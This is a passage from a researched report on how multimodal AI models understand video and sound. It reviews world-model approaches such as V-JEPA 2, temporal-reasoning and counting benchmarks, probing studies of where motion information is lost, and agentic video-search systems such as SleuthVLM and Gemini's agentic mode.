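| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | 3.4 times | 4.3 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 3.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Wu and colleagues | 2.2 times | 2.1 to 2.4 times |
| Khandelwal and colleagues | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |

Only Tong and colleagues found a clear difference. If their result for ordinary models held at larger sizes, a model with 100 billion parameters would need a ratio of image data to text data 14 times higher than a model with one billion. But their models learned to generate pictures by removing noise, which is a different task from answering questions about pictures. The other studies do not support a general rule that vision needs more data. None of the four measured how much long video with sound a model needs, so they don't show whether video needs more data.

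### Learning by predicting video

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, sees a more fundamental problem than a shortage of captions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he regards large language models as a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up called AMI. A world model predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. LeCun thinks a model should learn to do this mainly by watching, much as children do.

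A model can learn from video without captions by predicting missing or future pixels. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Position* that frame prediction could do for the physical world what next-token prediction did for language. LeCun objects that most pixels are not worth predicting. A model can learn that a dropped glass will fall and probably break, but if it has to predict pixels, it must also try to predict where every shard will land, which it can't know.

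The alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Assran and colleagues explain how V-JEPA 2 learns:

1. The system divides a clip into small blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels wide and high, and hides many of them.
2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these vectors to estimate the vectors of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct vectors. Training reduces the difference between the two.

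The system minimises ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁, where x is the clip with parts hidden, y the complete clip, E the encoder, Ē a copy of E that changes more slowly, P the predictor and Δ a marker for the hidden places. Because the target is a vector rather than a picture, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details. The encoder could also make prediction trivial by giving every clip the same vector. The slower copy, which training does not adjust directly, helps prevent this.

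V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of video. It then beat the previous best model by 44 percent, in relative terms, at predicting what people in kitchen videos would do next. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, it could guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. With a language model attached, it scored 84.0 on Perception Test, a benchmark of questions about videos. Tencent's 2026 report lists Gemini 3 Flash at 78.9 and WeMM-Video-35B-A3B at 80.4 on the same benchmark, although the test conditions may have differed. On TempCompass, which tests understanding of time and motion, V-JEPA 2 scored 76.9, well below Gemini's 88.1 and WeMM's 84.3.

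Newer JEPAs have improved at controlling robots. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) reports that success on tasks involving contact with objects rose from 28.6 percent with earlier JEPAs to 89.7 percent, and on longer tasks from 10.9 to 46.2 percent. At imitating demonstrations, LeWAM was competitive with established methods but not clearly better. *MJEPA* (2026) extends the approach to video with sound.

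This is good evidence that models can learn about motion from video without captions, but weaker evidence that language models are a dead end. V-JEPA 2 itself needed a language model to answer questions. It improved only slightly when trained on ten times more videos, which suggests that this way of learning does not remove the problem of repetitive data. Systems built on language models have the highest scores on Video-MME-v2 and have kept improving. LeCun could fairly reply that a test made of written questions favours such systems, and that folding laundry or driving a car would be a better test.

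The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers don't yet know what a world model should contain, or whether such an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence, according to the Chinese article *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026).

The two camps are closer in practice than in their public arguments. LeCun is one of the senior researchers behind *Beyond Language Modeling*, which trained a single model to predict both words and pictures. Robot navigation had to make up only about 1 percent of the training data for the model to become competitive at predicting how a view changes as a robot moves. *JEPA Guided Diffusion* (2026) combines the approaches differently, using V-JEPA 2.1 and language to guide a separate video generator.

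### Did developers simply prefer text and code?

Developers may also have put text and code first because they expected more revenue from them. Quartz calls world models "a side bet" and reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are spending tens of billions on scaling up language models. The spending alone doesn't explain the preference. Investors might favour language models because businesses will pay for them, because the technology already works, or both.

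Laboratories rarely state their reasons directly, and the reasons they give in technical papers are not about revenue. Tencent's team pointed to the shortage of checkable data. *Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper by Meta researchers, says that good text is running out while large amounts of unlabelled video remain "largely untapped". That explains why a laboratory would turn to video now, and suggests that text was sufficient until recently.

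Google DeepMind's main results table for Gemini 4 lists 17 benchmarks. Three test programming, three test cybersecurity, and two, listed under "multimodal understanding", involve charts and drawings. None tests video or audio. This might mean that Google expects its most valuable customers to care more about code and documents than about video.

A simpler explanation for the missing tests is that a video row would have had blanks for the competitors. The table compares Gemini with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's current models do not accept video or audio. The same page links to an announcement about agentic video understanding and includes a customer testimonial about turning everyday video into 3D scenes. The table shows what Google chose to advertise, so it is only weak evidence of what Google chose to train.

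Code is both valuable to businesses and easy to check, which makes it especially hard to separate the commercial explanation from the technical one. Competition mathematics is a better test, because few customers pay for solutions to olympiad problems, yet developers have trained and tested their models on them extensively. This suggests that automatic checking attracted developers to mathematics, although prestige and the hope of improving reasoning in general probably mattered too.

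Companies with large video businesses have commercial reasons to improve video models, but they have not escaped the lag, which suggests that a lack of commercial interest is not its main cause. Google owns YouTube, and its models are among the best at answering questions about video, but they remain well behind human experts on Video-MME-v2. Tencent already uses WeMM-Video in WeChat for livestream shopping and short dramas, and the model's training tasks included checking whether an advertisement matched the product. Even so, many of the reasoning problems used to train it had to come from still images.

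## Order, motion and counting

Captions train a model to name what is in a picture, but working out what happened between two pictures is a different skill. If one frame of the kitchen clip shows the glass on the counter and the next shows it in someone's hand, the person picked it up. In the reverse order, the person put it down. A model that recognises the glass, the hand and the counter perfectly still can't distinguish the two actions unless it uses the order of the frames.

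Many vision encoders process each frame separately, turning it into a vector. If the clip plays backwards, the encoder produces the same vectors in reverse order. No single vector contains the direction or speed of a movement, or the number of times it has happened, so the language model has to work these out by comparing vectors. Video encoders process several frames together and can represent the movement itself.

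### Checking that a model is watching

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 pairs of short videos that show the same people, objects and background but differ in timing. For example, a girl walking in a park gradually speeds up in one video and slows down in the other. The questions are whether she speeds up and whether she slows down, so the correct answer to each flips between the videos.

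A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both questions correctly for both videos. Random guessing achieves this (½)⁴ of the time, or about 6 percent. A model that ignores the video and always gives the same answer to the same question never does, so it can't get credit by relying on what usually happens in such a scene.

Li and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with part of the evidence missing:

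| What GPT-5 received | Single answers correct | Whole pairs correct | What a score near chance rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames in order | 77.3 | 46.3 | – |
| Question only | 47.3 | 1.5 | Guessing from the wording or general knowledge |
| One random frame | 52.2 | 4.5 | Finding the answer in a single picture |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6 | 3.0 | Finding the answer in the set of pictures, whatever their order |

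Researchers also reverse clips, which keeps neighbouring frames together and changes only the direction of motion, whereas shuffling destroys smooth motion. If reversing a clip changes the correct answer but not the model's answer, the model is not using direction.

These controls show that the questions require information about timing, but some of the remaining mistakes might have other causes, such as overlooking a small hand movement or misreading the question.

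The language prior can be much stronger on other tests. Bretti, Mettes and van Noord (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Movie Buffs?*, asked small models for the director, genre, writer and year of films. InternVL3 scored 77.1 percent from text such as the title and cast, and 46.7 percent from a clip alone. Adding the clip to the text did not improve the score, which was 76.0 percent with both.

### Order, direction and speed

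In *TimeBlind*, people got 98.2 percent of the pairs completely right. Gemini 3 Pro got 48.2 percent and GPT-5 got 46.3 percent, too close to say which model is better. Gemini 3 Pro got 76.2 percent of individual answers right, but that includes the pairs it solved completely. On the other pairs, it got (76.2 − 48.2) / (100 − 48.2), or 54 percent, of the answers right, while guessing would give 47 percent. It therefore seems to have solved nearly half the pairs and done little better than guess on the rest.

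The scores varied widely by skill:

| Skill | Example of a pair | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order and overlap | Picking up a book and a cup together, or one after the other | 49.1 | 69.4 |
| Direction | Moving towards the left or right of the frame | 40.0 | 24.3 |
| Speed | Opening a door quickly or slowly | 21.4 | 57.1 |
| Repetition | Picking up a cup twice or three times | 30.6 | 27.8 |

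Some of these categories are small. The speed scores, for example, are consistent with 6 and 16 correct pairs out of 28. The low scores for direction are still surprising, because people can easily see whether someone is moving left or right. The videos average 8.5 seconds and the models received one frame per second, so a quick movement may have appeared in only one or two frames.

### Counting repetitions

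*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) used clips cut from exercise videos, each containing 1 to 20 complete repetitions. The instruction was "Count the number of repetitions in this video. Return only an integer." The table shows how often two general models and ESCounts, a program built for counting, came within one of the correct number.

| | 1–6 repetitions | 7–13 | 14–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
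| ESCounts | 87.5 | 71.0 | 65.6 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 62.1 | 43.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

Qwen3-VL received only 16 frames per clip, so a clip with twenty repetitions had less than one frame per repetition, when Nyquist's rule requires two. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore ran a second test with eight frames per repetition. As the count went from five repetitions to twenty, Qwen3-VL's average error rose from 2.9 to 7.9 and Cosmos-Reason2's from 2.5 to 4.6. The researchers conclude that high counts remain harder even with enough frames.

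That is true of the absolute error, but the error fell as a share of the correct count, from 59 to 39 percent for Qwen3-VL and from 49 to 23 percent for Cosmos-Reason2. Sparse frames may therefore explain more of the collapse at high counts than the paper suggests, but they can't explain why a model given 40 frames of five push-ups would be off by two or three. Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested only open models with about seven or eight billion parameters, so larger commercial models may count better.

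### Finding the right moment

A temporal grounding question about the kitchen clip might be "When does the glass hit the floor?", with an answer in seconds. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill, finding the frames that come before or after a given action. In one question, someone sits down during the first 3.8 seconds, and the correct option shows the frames from 10.3 to 15.2 seconds, in which the person smiles. The wrong options include scrambled frames, a reversed sequence and frames of the wrong action.

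Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 30.0 percent and the newer Kimi-K2.6 scored 33.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Ten people who tried a subset of the questions scored 44 percent, so the task is hard for people too. Chakraborty and colleagues make no claim about how models compare with people.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.9 percent when the options were written descriptions and 30.0 percent when they were pictures. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models reason much better about text than about pictures, but the picture version also requires a model to notice that a sequence is running backwards. In the text version, two of the wrong options describe actions from other videos, so a model can reject them without knowing the order of events. Harder written options lowered the score only to 71.5 percent, which supports that interpretation, but those options still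 did not require the model to spot reversed frames.

In a second task, the model saw the start of a simulation of stacked blocks and chose the frames that came next. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when the options were pictures (69.6 percent) than when they were captions of the same pictures (45.1 percent). On the picture version, people scored 80 percent and Kimi-K2.6 scored 28.4 percent.

The third task tested whether models "remember" something they only inferred. The researchers cut a key moment, such as a shoe leaving a foot, then showed the missing frame and asked if it had been in the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes to 83 percent of the frames that had been there and 67 percent of those that hadn't. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the figures were 57 and 37 percent. Psychologists measure the ability to tell the two cases apart with

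d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. Both models had a d′ of 0.51. Gemini was no worse at telling the frames apart, only readier to say yes. With just 20 source videos, these figures are rough.

Models can also describe an event correctly but misplace it in time. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) reports that on the longer sound recordings in its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 54 percent for describing events but below 10 percent for placing them in time. The timing accuracy of the newer Gemini 3 Flash stayed steady as the recordings got longer.

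### Keeping track of a place

*Does Local Video Understanding Transfer Across Encounters?* (Tan, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces EgoGears, a test based on 126 recordings by people walking or running along 39 outdoor routes. It has 567 questions about single clips and 1,487 that require a model to connect several clips or follow a whole recording. In one example, two people pass the same doors in opposite directions. The model has to recognise the place and detect that a sculpture and some benches have switched sides. It earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others.

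On the 1,487 longer questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.4 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 78.3. But on 87 questions about the sequence of turns along a route, they scored 16.1, 29.9 and 33.3 percent, while random guessing would score 15.5. No single frame shows the whole route, so the model has to recognise each turn and remember the order, and one mistake can make the whole answer wrong.

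The weakness also appeared in short clips. Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 75.4 percent of questions about where things were relative to the walker, but only 53.1 percent of those about the walker's path.

Tan and colleagues report no human score, so how far the models are from human ability is unknown. Models may also have lost some points because some of the test's own answers are doubtful. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 90.6 percent on the 445 questions whose answers human reviewers had confirmed, although those questions may be easier. Gemini models also wrote the draft questions, which could favour them. The researchers estimate that using Gemini to settle disputed answers raised its scores by about 1.5 points, but this estimate excludes any effect of Gemini writing the draft questions.

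### Following charts as they change

News and educational videos often present data in animated charts, so viewers have to combine figures that appear at different times. *DataVista* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,775 questions about 961 such videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.0 percent, and people scored 91.7 percent.

The test conditions favoured people, who watched the full videos with sound. The models received 50 frames without sound, and their overall scores combine runs with and without subtitles. Given the original video and sound, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73.5 percent, which narrows the gap with people from 21.7 to 18.2 points.

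Xie and colleagues also gave five models the questions without any frames:

| Type of question | Question only | With frames | People, with full video and sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | 39.4 | 71.4 | 97.1 |
| Connecting information over time | 37.9 | 52.6 | 89.0 |
| Understanding the narrative | 48.0 | 53.1 | 86.8 |

Adding frames raised the models' scores by 32 points on questions about reading data but by only 5 on questions about understanding the narrative. People's scores show that the videos contain much more of the information needed to answer the narrative questions. The models either failed to use that information or lacked something that was only in the sound or in frames they weren't given.

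The researchers examined 120 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers and classed 47.5 percent as errors of perception, even though the relevant frames were available. In one case, the model misread the Nintendo Wii's sales over three years as 45 million instead of about 20 million. Another 42.5 percent were errors of reasoning, mostly about whether a fact supported a claim. A model can therefore get a question about change wrong for reasons other than failing to perceive the change.

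### Whether newer models do better

Newer models usually score higher on these tests, but the size of the improvement varies.

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TimeBlind*, whole pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43.5 | Gemini 3 Pro, 48.2 | 98.2 | 6.3 |
| *Not Another Text Benchmark*, finding frames | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.0 | Kimi-K2.6, 33.5 | 44 | 25 |
| *DataVista* | GPT-4o, 57.1 | GPT-5, 67.4 | 91.7 | 20.8 |
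| EgoGears, longer questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56.4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 78.3 | – | about 7 |

The rise on *TimeBlind* is only slightly larger than the margin of error. EgoGears is the best evidence of rapid progress, because its results cover three generations of one company's models under the same conditions. The other three tests have no results for any Gemini model newer than 3.1 Pro, and none of the four covers Gemini 4 Neon. The four tests may therefore understate what the best current models can do, particularly *TimeBlind*, where the newest models tested date from 2025.

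### Where the information gets lost

Researchers have three main explanations for these failures. The model may receive too few frames, its encoder may miss motion because it was trained on still images, or the language model may fail to use information the encoder supplies.

Missing frames are clearly part of the problem. When Li and colleagues raised the frame rate in *TimeBlind* from 1 to 5 frames per second (fps), Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 48.2 to 56.2 percent, which closed about a sixth of its gap to people. But at 10 fps its score fell to 49.7 percent, and the other three models tested also did worse than at 5 fps. Missing frames can't explain why a model does worse with twice as many. In *DataVista*, going from 8 to 32 frames raised scores for reading data by 11.6 points, but scores on questions about change over time rose by only 4.7.

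*Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell if a video clip was playing forwards or backwards. People were right 89.2 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9 percent and GPT-4o 52.6 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers also tested open models with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's internal vectors. Probes on three encoders trained on still pictures scored about 50 percent, while probes on three video encoders scored 81 to 89 percent.

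This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the probe, as Han and colleagues describe it, takes a weighted average of the encoder's vectors, which is the same whatever their order. With an encoder that processes each frame separately, the probe therefore had to score 50 percent, even though the order of the vectors still contained the answer. Two complete Qwen models with encoders of this kind provide better evidence. Their language models received the frames in order and were trained on the task, but still scored only about 49 percent.

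Even with a good video encoder, the adapter between it and the language model could lose the information. One common type of adapter, which summarises the clip in a fixed set of tokens, left the complete model close to chance. With the same encoder, an adapter that kept each time step separate raised accuracy to 95.1 percent. The best redesigned model reached 98.1 percent, above the human score, but it had been trained on reversed clips. This training added only 1.3 points on TVBench, a broader test of temporal reasoning.

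**The language model fails to use count information it receives.** Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained a probe to estimate counts from a model's last internal state before it writes its answer. On real clips with equal numbers of each count, Qwen3-VL's answers were off by 7.9 on average, compared with 3.1 for the probe and 5.0 for always answering "ten". On simple animations, such as a flashing disc, the probe came within one of the correct count 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 17.5 percent for the model. The model's answers clustered on a few numbers. When the researchers compared the words "one" to "twenty" as possible answers, Qwen3-VL's output settled on "fifteen" whatever the clip showed.

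The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 1,000 labelled clips and the model was not. The result shows that the model's internal state contained information about the count, but does not show that the model had learned to turn that information into a number.

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) found that the information faded earlier. A probe could read the direction of time with 73.1 percent accuracy in a vision encoder, but with only 53.0 percent in the language model's last layer. The information might have survived there in a form that a simple probe can't read. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (2026) found that probes could detect motion in driving videos even when the model's answers were wrong, and that a little extra training often made the answers nearly perfect.

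If light training works that well, the language model probably lacked practice rather than the ability to represent motion. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) applies the same idea by leaving a video encoder unchanged and training the language model on questions about reversed, shuffled and re-timed clips. Such questions are easy to generate with software because the edit made to each clip determines the correct answer.

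Evidence about what happens inside these models comes from open models, most of them small. Outside researchers can measure how much extra frames help Gemini or GPT-5, but they can't attach probes to those models to find out whether the remaining mistakes begin in the encoder, the adapter or the language model.

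## Long videos, and models that choose what to watch

Most of the clips in those tests last seconds or minutes. In a two-hour recording, a model also has to find the right moment before it can interpret it, and it can fail to do so even if the whole recording fits in its context window. Developers now let models search a video and load only the parts they need. This has reduced the computation long videos require and often raised scores. Some of the best results on video with sound now come from a system whose main model can't process audio.

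### Why length makes questions harder

Suppose the 20-second kitchen clip is part of a two-hour home video, and someone asks what the person said after the glass broke. The clip makes up less than 0.3 percent of the recording. A model that receives 128 evenly spaced frames gets one every 56 seconds, so it will probably get no frames from the clip.

At one frame per second, the model does get the clip, along with almost 7,200 other frames. Some of these may show the same person, the same kitchen or another glass. Because attention weights add up to one, misleading tokens that match the question well take weight away from the right ones. Researchers call the loss of accuracy as inputs grow "context rot". *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives context rot and cost as reasons not to load whole videos.

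The evidence for other questions is scattered across the recording. To count the glasses that break in a two-hour video, a model has to find every one and confirm that it missed none.

### How much video a question requires

A question about a long video can be easy, because the answer may depend on only a few seconds of it. *VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures each question's "continuous certificate length", the shortest unbroken stretch of video that contains all the necessary evidence. If one clue appears at minute 5 and another at minute 65, the length is an hour, even if each clue lasts a second.

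By this measure, older tests of long video are less demanding than they look. In samples of 100 questions from each test, LVBench questions required an average of 4.1 minutes, though its videos average 68 minutes. Questions from LVOmniBench, which tests video with sound, required 0.8 minutes, though its videos average about 35. *VideoOdyssey* uses 100 YouTube videos that last from one to more than four hours. Its 1,618 visual questions require 16 minutes on average, and another 1,062 questions, which need both pictures and sound, require 12.8. A minority of questions that require far longer raises these averages, and 57 percent of the visual questions require less than three minutes.

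Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 56.3 percent on the visual questions and 46.1 percent on those that need sound. People scored 84.4 and 80.7 percent, and guessing would score 25 percent. Part of this gap comes from the test conditions. The leading models received 128 frames for the visual questions, or one every 51 seconds in an average video. One question is about when a flamingo first and last appears. The four options for its first appearance are one second apart, and those for its last appearance are all within 42 seconds, so no model could reliably choose between them from such widely spaced frames.

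He and colleagues also gave models only the relevant stretch of video, which separates the problem of distraction from that of missing detail. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the visual questions, grouped by the length of video they require.

| Input | All | Under 30 s | 30 s to 3 min | 3 to 15 min | 15 to 60 min | Over 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole video, 128 frames | 50.4 | 47.1 | 49.5 | 53.8 | 54.4 | 50.4 |
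| Relevant stretch, same gap between frames | 53.7 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 54.0 | 48.2 |
| Relevant stretch, up to 128 frames | 59.8 | 67.9 | 72.3 | 56.9 | 38.6 | 40.9 |

Removing the irrelevant video without adding detail raised this model's overall score by 3.3 points, and adding more frames from the relevant stretch raised it by another 6.1, so missing detail was the bigger problem. Distraction mattered more for Gemini 3 Flash on the questions that need sound. Its score rose from 44.3 to 53.4 when the irrelevant video was removed, and only to 55.5 with the extra frames.

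Even when given the relevant 30 seconds of video at one frame per second, Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly answered about a third of the questions that require the least footage. People who had the full videos correctly answered 90.7 percent of those questions, and 74.5 percent of the questions that require more than an hour of footage.

The drop to 38.6 percent in the table is harder to explain. He and colleagues attribute such drops to long stretches containing so much information that they overload the model. But Gemini 2.5 Pro received 128 frames in both the first and last rows, and Qwen3-VL-235B improved from 39.0 to 48.5 on the same group of questions. The drop may therefore be specific to one model.

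### How a model searches

In agentic video understanding, the model works in a loop. One of the runs that Wu and colleagues published for their system SleuthVLM involves a 38-minute show and a question about how many people are on screen when someone mentions a goldfish:

1. The model reads the question and picks out the word "goldfish".
2. It searches the transcript, which has 991 lines, and finds the remark at 20:37.
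3. It loads a sheet of small frames from 20:35 to 20:55, which shows a row of seated volunteers, some slumped against each other.
4. It needs more detail, so it extracts a full-resolution frame, enlarges the crowded part and checks more closely spaced frames from the same seconds.
5. It decides that the evidence is sufficient and answers six. Otherwise it would have gone back to searching.

The model viewed four images, all from the same 20 seconds. For a fast event such as the falling glass, the model would load a few seconds at a higher frame rate in step 4.

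The saving comes from using closely spaced frames only where they matter. If the model looks at windows of length L₁, L₂, … with gaps of Δ₁, Δ₂, … between frames, it loads

L₁/Δ₁ + L₂/Δ₂ + …

frames in total. For a two-hour video, an overview with a frame every 150 seconds takes 48 frames, one minute at 1 fps takes 60, and four seconds at 8 fps take 32. That makes 140 frames, compared with 7,200 for the whole video at 1 fps, and the final four seconds have eight times the detail.

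The loop can also fail to end. Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes repeated nearly the same search until it ran out of context. On 217 questions where this happened, another model, Kimi K2.6, left 14.7 percent unanswered. When the system warned Kimi that its budget was running out, it answered every question, and its accuracy rose from 35.0 to 43.8 percent.

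### Google's release of September 2026

Developers could already build such loops themselves. On September 1, 2026, Google added one to three of its Flash models, and it later extended the feature to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, reported up to 88 percent fewer tokens, up to 66 percent lower cost and up to 7 percent higher accuracy. These figures do not all describe the same test, as PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital advertising, pointed out. It listed the results from Google's charts for Gemini 3.7 Flash:

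| Test | Tokens per query, fixed rate | Tokens per query, agentic | Accuracy, fixed rate | Accuracy, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, complex reasoning | 80,900 | 33,600 | 73.7 | 79.0 |
| 1H-VideoQA, long videos | 397,600 | 47,700 | 87.5 | 88.5 |
| LVBench, long videos | 300,300 | 36,000 | 85.1 | 88.6 |

The 7 percent gain is the relative rise in accuracy on Minerva, where accuracy rose by 5.3 points and token use fell by only 58 percent. On 1H-VideoQA, token use fell by 88 percent and accuracy rose by one point. The main benefit for long videos was therefore lower token use, with accuracy about the same or slightly better.

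None of the charts shows the 66 percent cost reduction. PPC Land estimated from one of them that the cost of a 1H-VideoQA query fell from about $0.25 to $0.10, a saving of 60 percent. Cost fell less than token use, probably because the model writes more reasoning as it searches. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, a token the model writes costs five times as much as one it reads.

The loop also takes time, because each search has to finish before the model can choose the next. Google's developer guide recommends fixed-rate processing for clips under five minutes when speed matters, and for tasks that need frame-level precision throughout a clip. Counting every jump in a rope-skipping video is one such task, because every part of the video is relevant.

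Searching may also work less well when the evidence for an answer is spread over a long stretch of video, but there is little data on this. He and colleagues tested an older search system, Deep Video Discovery, on 150 questions. On the 85 questions that require less than three minutes of video, the system with GPT-5.2 inspecting the frames got five more right than GPT-5.2 alone. On the 45 that require 3 to 60 minutes, it got three fewer right. With the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, it got eight fewer right on those 45. Newer systems might do better.

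Searching also doesn't always beat a strong model that takes in the video directly. Baidu's system, which used Claude Opus 4.6 to plan the search and Gemini 3.1 Pro to inspect the frames, scored 85.1 percent on the long videos in Video-MME, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 86.2. The system's context peaked at about 51,000 tokens instead of 179,000, but its total use was probably higher than that peak, because an agent rereads its earlier steps each time it acts.

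### SleuthVLM

SleuthVLM is the agent with the highest score on Video-MME-v2. Its main model, Claude Opus 5.5, receives no sound. According to Wu and colleagues, it works with four files:

- a muted copy of the video
- the question and its options
- a transcript with start and end times, which also marks every stretch of three seconds or more without words
- a list of every word with its own start and end time

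A speech recogniser transcribes each video once, except on Video-MME-v2, where the system uses the official subtitles. The model can search the transcript, run short programs, enlarge part of a frame, view sheets of up to 64 small frames, and watch clips of up to 30 seconds at 1 to 8 fps. It has no internet access and cannot extract the soundtrack. For each question, it may use up to 50 turns, 30 images, 10 clips and 30 minutes.

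Besides Video-MME-v2, Wu and colleagues used four tests of video with sound. The table compares SleuthVLM with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which can process audio. In the last column, Gemini also runs as an agent, using software from the Qwen Team.

| Test | Typical length | SleuthVLM with Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, single pass | Gemini 3.8 Flash, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily-Omni | 30 or 60 seconds | 84.4 | 84.0 | – |
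| WorldSense | 2.4 minutes | 70.1 | 69.6 | – |
| OmniVideoBench | 6.4 minutes | 69.9 | 65.2 | 70.1 |
| LVOmniBench | 34.6 minutes | 75.5 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

SleuthVLM and Gemini were practically equal on short clips, but SleuthVLM led by almost five points on longer videos, where a single pass is more likely to miss something. Much of that lead disappeared when Gemini could search too. When Gemini 3.8 Flash used SleuthVLM's tools and could also listen to short extracts, it scored 74.4 percent on LVOmniBench, too close to SleuthVLM's score to show which model is better.

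An ablation removes one part of a system to find out how much it contributes. Wu and colleagues ran their ablations with a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, in place of Opus 5.5. Without the transcript, the model's score fell from 80.3 to 62.9 percent on Daily-Omni and from 60.2 to 43.6 percent on LVOmniBench. It also viewed about 15 images per question on LVOmniBench instead of 9, so it had been using the transcript to decide where to look as well as to learn what people said. Removing only the times of individual words lowered the score by 1.3 points on each test.

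The value of searching is harder to isolate. Wu and colleagues credit it with most of a 12-point lead over TFO, a method that gives a model frames and a transcript in a single pass, but TFO used an older model. In better comparisons, which kept the model the same, SleuthVLM's tools raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on LVOmniBench by 3.7 points and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's by 7.3, although both models also gained a transcript. The tools lowered an older model's average over the four tests, with Qwen3-Omni-30B falling from 50.0 to 37.8 percent, so a model needs some skill at planning before it can benefit from searching.

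**Time and computation.** On LVOmniBench, SleuthVLM with Opus 5.5 averaged 9.5 turns and 5.3 minutes per question, while Gemini 3.8 Flash with the same tools averaged 26.2 turns and 17.8 minutes. Transcription added little time, since one processor transcribed 302 hours of sound in less than two hours. A five-minute wait is acceptable when searching an archive but far too long in a conversation.

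**Where it still fails.** Opus 5.5 had the best or joint best score on seven of the nine types of question in LVOmniBench. The exceptions were the two types about sound itself:

| Type of question | Opus 5.5, transcript only | Gemini 3.8 Flash, transcript and listening |
|---|---|---|
| Non-speech sounds (81 questions) | 58.0 | 67.9 |
| Music (89 questions) | 68.5 | 73.0 |
| Logical reasoning (109 questions) | 82.6 | 77.1 |

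These groups are small, and the gap on non-speech sounds is eight questions. On another test, Opus 5.5 failed a question about how many octaves three instruments spanned as they tuned up. It could see the instruments but not hear the notes, so it relied on their usual tuning and answered three. With an added tool for measuring frequencies, it found notes near 146.5, 294 and 587 hertz. Each octave doubles the frequency, so the span was log₂(587/146.5), or about two octaves, which was correct.

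Some of the remaining mistakes don't involve sound. On Video-MME-v2, SleuthVLM's non-linear score was about 16 points below the experts' at Level 1 (79.0) and about 35 points below at Level 3, the reasoning level (52.6).

### Do tools make native video and audio unnecessary?

SleuthVLM's results have intensified a dispute about how to build these systems. Some argue that a strong reasoning model with good tools needs native video and audio input much less, while others object that transcripts and selected frames lose tone, non-speech sound and fast motion.

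Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers*, argued for giving models tools several months before SleuthVLM. They gave models that accept only text and pictures ordinary software for extracting frames and transcribing speech. With these tools, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting scored 75.0 percent on the OmniGAIA test, while the best native model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 66.1.

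However, OmniGAIA favours the use of tools. To answer one question, a model must find the distance between a place on a campus sign and a sports facility in an audio guide, which mostly requires reading, transcribing and looking things up. At a lower reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 scored 61.4 percent with access to images and 64.4 percent without it. This doesn't show that images are unimportant in general, since losing them cut the same model's score on LVOmniBench from 58 to 41 percent.

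Native models still led on some tests in that study. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90 percent on the first level of SocialOmni, a test of recognising people and social situations from pictures and sound, while the best agent scored 75 percent. Gemini also led on LVOmniBench, by 69 to 58 percent. SleuthVLM has since scored 75.5 percent on that test without audio input, although Chen and colleagues had used only a sample of the questions. Gemini's lead on LVOmniBench therefore depended less on processing audio than it seemed to.

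For non-speech sound, the evidence favours models that process audio natively, but the effect on total scores is small. Wu and colleagues gave the Qwen3.8-27B version of SleuthVLM a tool that sends short extracts to a separate audio model and returns a written description. Accuracy rose from 48.9 to 58.7 percent on 448 questions about music, but by only 1.0 to 1.7 points on each complete test, because most questions depend on speech (75 percent in LVOmniBench).

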